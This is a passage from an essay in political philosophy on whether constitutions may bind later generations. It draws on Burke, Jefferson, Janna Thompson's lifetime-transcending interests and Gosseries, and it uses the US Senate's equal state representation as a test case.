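Rothwell denies that a real commitment must be self-imposed and thinks of a commitment as a relation between concepts. If X excludes Y, anyone who chooses X has to do without Y, whatever she feels about it. People are under many such constraints before they choose anything. Some commitments are natural, such as the human need for food. Others are social, because people create them together through practices such as law. A girl born in Ohio is a citizen from birth and may have to serve on a jury at eighteen, though she never chose to be a citizen.

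So Rothwell accepts that constitutions bind people who didn't choose them, and doesn't see this as an objection. She is also willing to call such constitutions undemocratic, on some conceptions of democracy, because she thinks a check on power should sometimes conflict with that power.

Elster doubted that a constitution can bind anyone, because people can always act outside it. Rothwell answers by comparing a constitution to a promise. A promise not to eat the last piece of cake can't physically stop anyone from eating it, but it makes eating it wrong when it wasn't before. Similarly, a government that ignores its own constitution shows its citizens and other governments that they can't trust its word. This is a good answer to Elster, but it fits poorly with the rest of Rothwell's theory, because a promise normally commits only the person who made it.

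Being committed in Rothwell's sense isn't by itself a reason to comply. The law of 1850 put a man born into slavery in a category with many requirements, and he had no duty to meet any of them. She herself says that fitting the rules of a practice has no special moral status. The reason to comply comes from another part of her argument, where she says that people can't survive without a society, and that a society breaks up if too many of its members die, leave or revolt. She thinks a constitution should record what history has taught about preventing this. A rule that helps hold a society together should be kept as long as it does so, whoever wrote it.

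Her support for entrenchment is more qualified. She distinguishes breaking a commitment by ignoring it from undoing it by a recognised route such as amendment. Members of a society can together undo a social commitment that none of them could escape alone, and a state that amends its constitution by the agreed procedure is still respecting it. But a state that constantly amends its constitution is about as reliable as a man who always needs to be let off his promises. She also warns that if amendment is too difficult, people may stop bothering with the procedure, which would weaken the constitution. She doesn't think entrenchment is strictly necessary, since people could pass on the same lessons through stories, though a constitution may be the best method so far.

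Rothwell and Strauss disagree about how to write such a document. Rothwell wants precise language, because citizens who read a vague guarantee differently will each believe that the state has violated their rights. Strauss admires the American Constitution for being precise about matters like terms of office and general about matters like equality. Most of those who adopted the Fourteenth Amendment thought it allowed segregated schools, and if they had written that down, later judges could not have read the amendment to forbid them. Strauss seems to be right about constitutions that are hard to amend. But a vaguer text leaves more for judges to decide, which was Waldron's complaint.

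### Burke's partnership

None of the reasons given so far for keeping old law is owed to the dead, but Edmund Burke thought the dead had a stake in it too. *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) describes the state as a partnership in science, art and virtue, unlike a partnership to trade in pepper and coffee, which the partners can dissolve whenever they like. Because even many generations can't complete such work, Burke counts the dead and the unborn as partners along with the living.

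Burke also believed that a political body keeps its identity over time, but the image of a partnership doesn't depend on this, since partners are separate people. In a passage that Strauss quotes, Burke calls the living "temporary possessors and life-renters" who shouldn't act as if they were the estate's complete masters. This is almost the same as Jefferson's idea that the living hold the earth in usufruct, but Jefferson inferred that the dead can't tell the living how to use it, while Burke inferred that the living must not ruin it for whoever comes next. These conclusions are compatible.

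Burke gives entrenchment less support than his reputation suggests. He feared that if people changed the state as often as fashions change, no generation would be linked to another, and men would be little better than "the flies of a summer". That is a reason to change the state slowly, but he also held that liberties and restraints vary with circumstances, "admit to infinite modifications", and can't rest on any abstract rule. A clause that fixes the membership of the Senate for ever seems to be such a rule. The British constitution he was defending had no entrenched clauses.

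Burke wanted something to restrain the people's passions, but he said this had to be a power "out of themselves", which their own will could not control. His view therefore gives little support to the idea that a people restrains itself.

### Interests that outlast a lifetime

The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson gives a more exact reason for taking the dead into account. Many philosophers ask what rational people would agree to, and some extend this to an imaginary contract among all generations. Thompson instead starts from what she calls lifetime-transcending interests, as Wilhelm (2012) explains in *Janna Thompson*, a review of her book *Intergenerational Justice*. These are interests in things that happen before a person is born or after she dies. A woman may want her grandchildren to speak her language, for example, or her country to keep a treaty she helped negotiate.

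Thompson then argues from consistency that if we think our successors ought to respect interests of this kind, we must accept that we ought to respect similar interests of our predecessors. For example, a woman who burned her father's will can't reasonably expect others to respect hers.

The argument from consistency works between different people, so it needs no lasting agent. Thompson does think membership matters. According to a University of Notre Dame course page, God and the Good Life's *Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"*, she holds that individuals don't exist apart from their society, which connects them to its past and future members. Strauss would worry about citizens who feel no such connection. But the argument applies to anyone who makes demands on the future, including an immigrant who arrived last year and wants the country to keep its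 promises to her children.

How much consistency requires of people depends on what they expect of later generations. Governments sign treaties and sell bonds that run for decades, and they expect later governments to honour them, so they can't consistently disown the ones they inherited. People have more choice about constitutional rules. A citizen may hope that her great-grandchildren will keep free speech but still want them to decide for themselves. Consistency then requires only that she seriously consider her ancestors' views before she votes to overturn their rules.

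But if she wants her generation's amendments to withstand a later majority, she has to accept older amendments on the same terms. Thompson's argument is therefore awkward for a movement that objects to being bound by past generations while drafting a clause that only a two-thirds vote could remove. The argument gives people who don't want to entrench anything no reason to accept entrenchment.

### Two senators for every state

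These reasons lead to different results depending on how the generations are related. The rule that each American state has two senators is a good test, because under Article V even an amendment cannot take away a state's equal vote without its consent. In 1790 Virginia had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware, while California now has more than sixty times as many as Wyoming. Strauss calls the Senate malapportioned, but he thinks a court would cause serious instability by departing from the rule, because it is clear, everyone knows it, and it affects which laws are valid. He also notes that Congress arguably disregarded the rule during Reconstruction by keeping Southern states out.

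Suppose the challenge comes from voters instead of a court. After ten years of argument, 60 per cent of Americans want to allot Senate seats by population, but the small states refuse to consent.

If Americans past and present are one agent, that agent made the rule it now wants to drop, so the dead-hand objection does not apply. But the people can release itself from the rule, as the Russian nobleman could release his wife from her promise, unless its judgment is impaired or it has promised something to someone else. Impairment is unlikely after ten years of argument. The small states can claim a promise, since Delaware joined the Union on these terms in 1787 and Wyoming in 1890. This may entitle them to some compensation, or even to refuse to release the people, much as a creditor can. Their claim would then rest on what the people owes to others rather than on self-binding.

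If the generations are distinct but cooperate, each owes the others fair terms, as in Ferrara's principle of vertical reciprocity. Living Americans can complain that the founders, who could start a new government with nine states, made equal Senate seats unchangeable without the consent of every state that would lose by the change. Allocating seats by population would leave later citizens at least as free, so they would have no complaint about it. Still, people who share a project shouldn't scrap each other's work on impulse, which justifies some hurdle that a lasting majority can clear, such as approval by two successive Congresses.

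If the generations are separate agents, the founders' wishes have no authority. Gosseries, who defends the serial view, connects one argument for it to the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects. A change to the Senate would affect everyone living under the laws of Congress, but it can't affect the delegates of 1787. The inherited rule must then be justified by its present effects, including the trouble it saves by being settled, and a simple majority may end it.

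Even if generations are strangers to one another, the living may not treat later ones as they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent asymmetry of power, in which the living can set back the interests of future people and even influence what they will want. Future people can't bargain or retaliate, so they need more protection than a neighbouring country does. The living would therefore wrong them by entrenching a new rule merely because it suits the present majority.

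| How the generations are related | Who may complain | What justification the rule needs | How easy repeal must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The people, if the procedure stops it from releasing itself; anyone to whom it made a promise, if it breaks it | Evidence that the present wish is a lapse, or that others relied on the rule | A majority that has thought it over is enough, unless someone holds a promise |
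| Several cooperating agents | Any living or later generation that gets worse terms than another gave itself | Terms that each generation could reasonably accept | Harder than for an ordinary law, but within reach of a lasting majority |
| Strangers | The living, about rules they can't remove; later people, about what the living impose on them | The good the rule does now | A simple majority is enough, unless the repeal would take away later majorities' power to decide |

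Defenders of entrenchment usually want the people to be one agent. But if nobody has been promised that the states will keep equal votes in the Senate, that view lets the majority change the rule almost as easily as the view that the generations are strangers. The view that the generations cooperate protects the rule more, but still far less than Article V, which lets Wyoming keep its equal vote for as long as it likes.

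A rancher in Wyoming might object that, without his state's extra share of the Senate, larger states would ignore people like him. He would be asking other living citizens for fair treatment, and they would owe him an answer whether or not the generations form a single agent. But a farm worker in California's Central Valley could also say that Los Angeles and San Francisco ignore her, and she has no extra share of the Senate to protect her.
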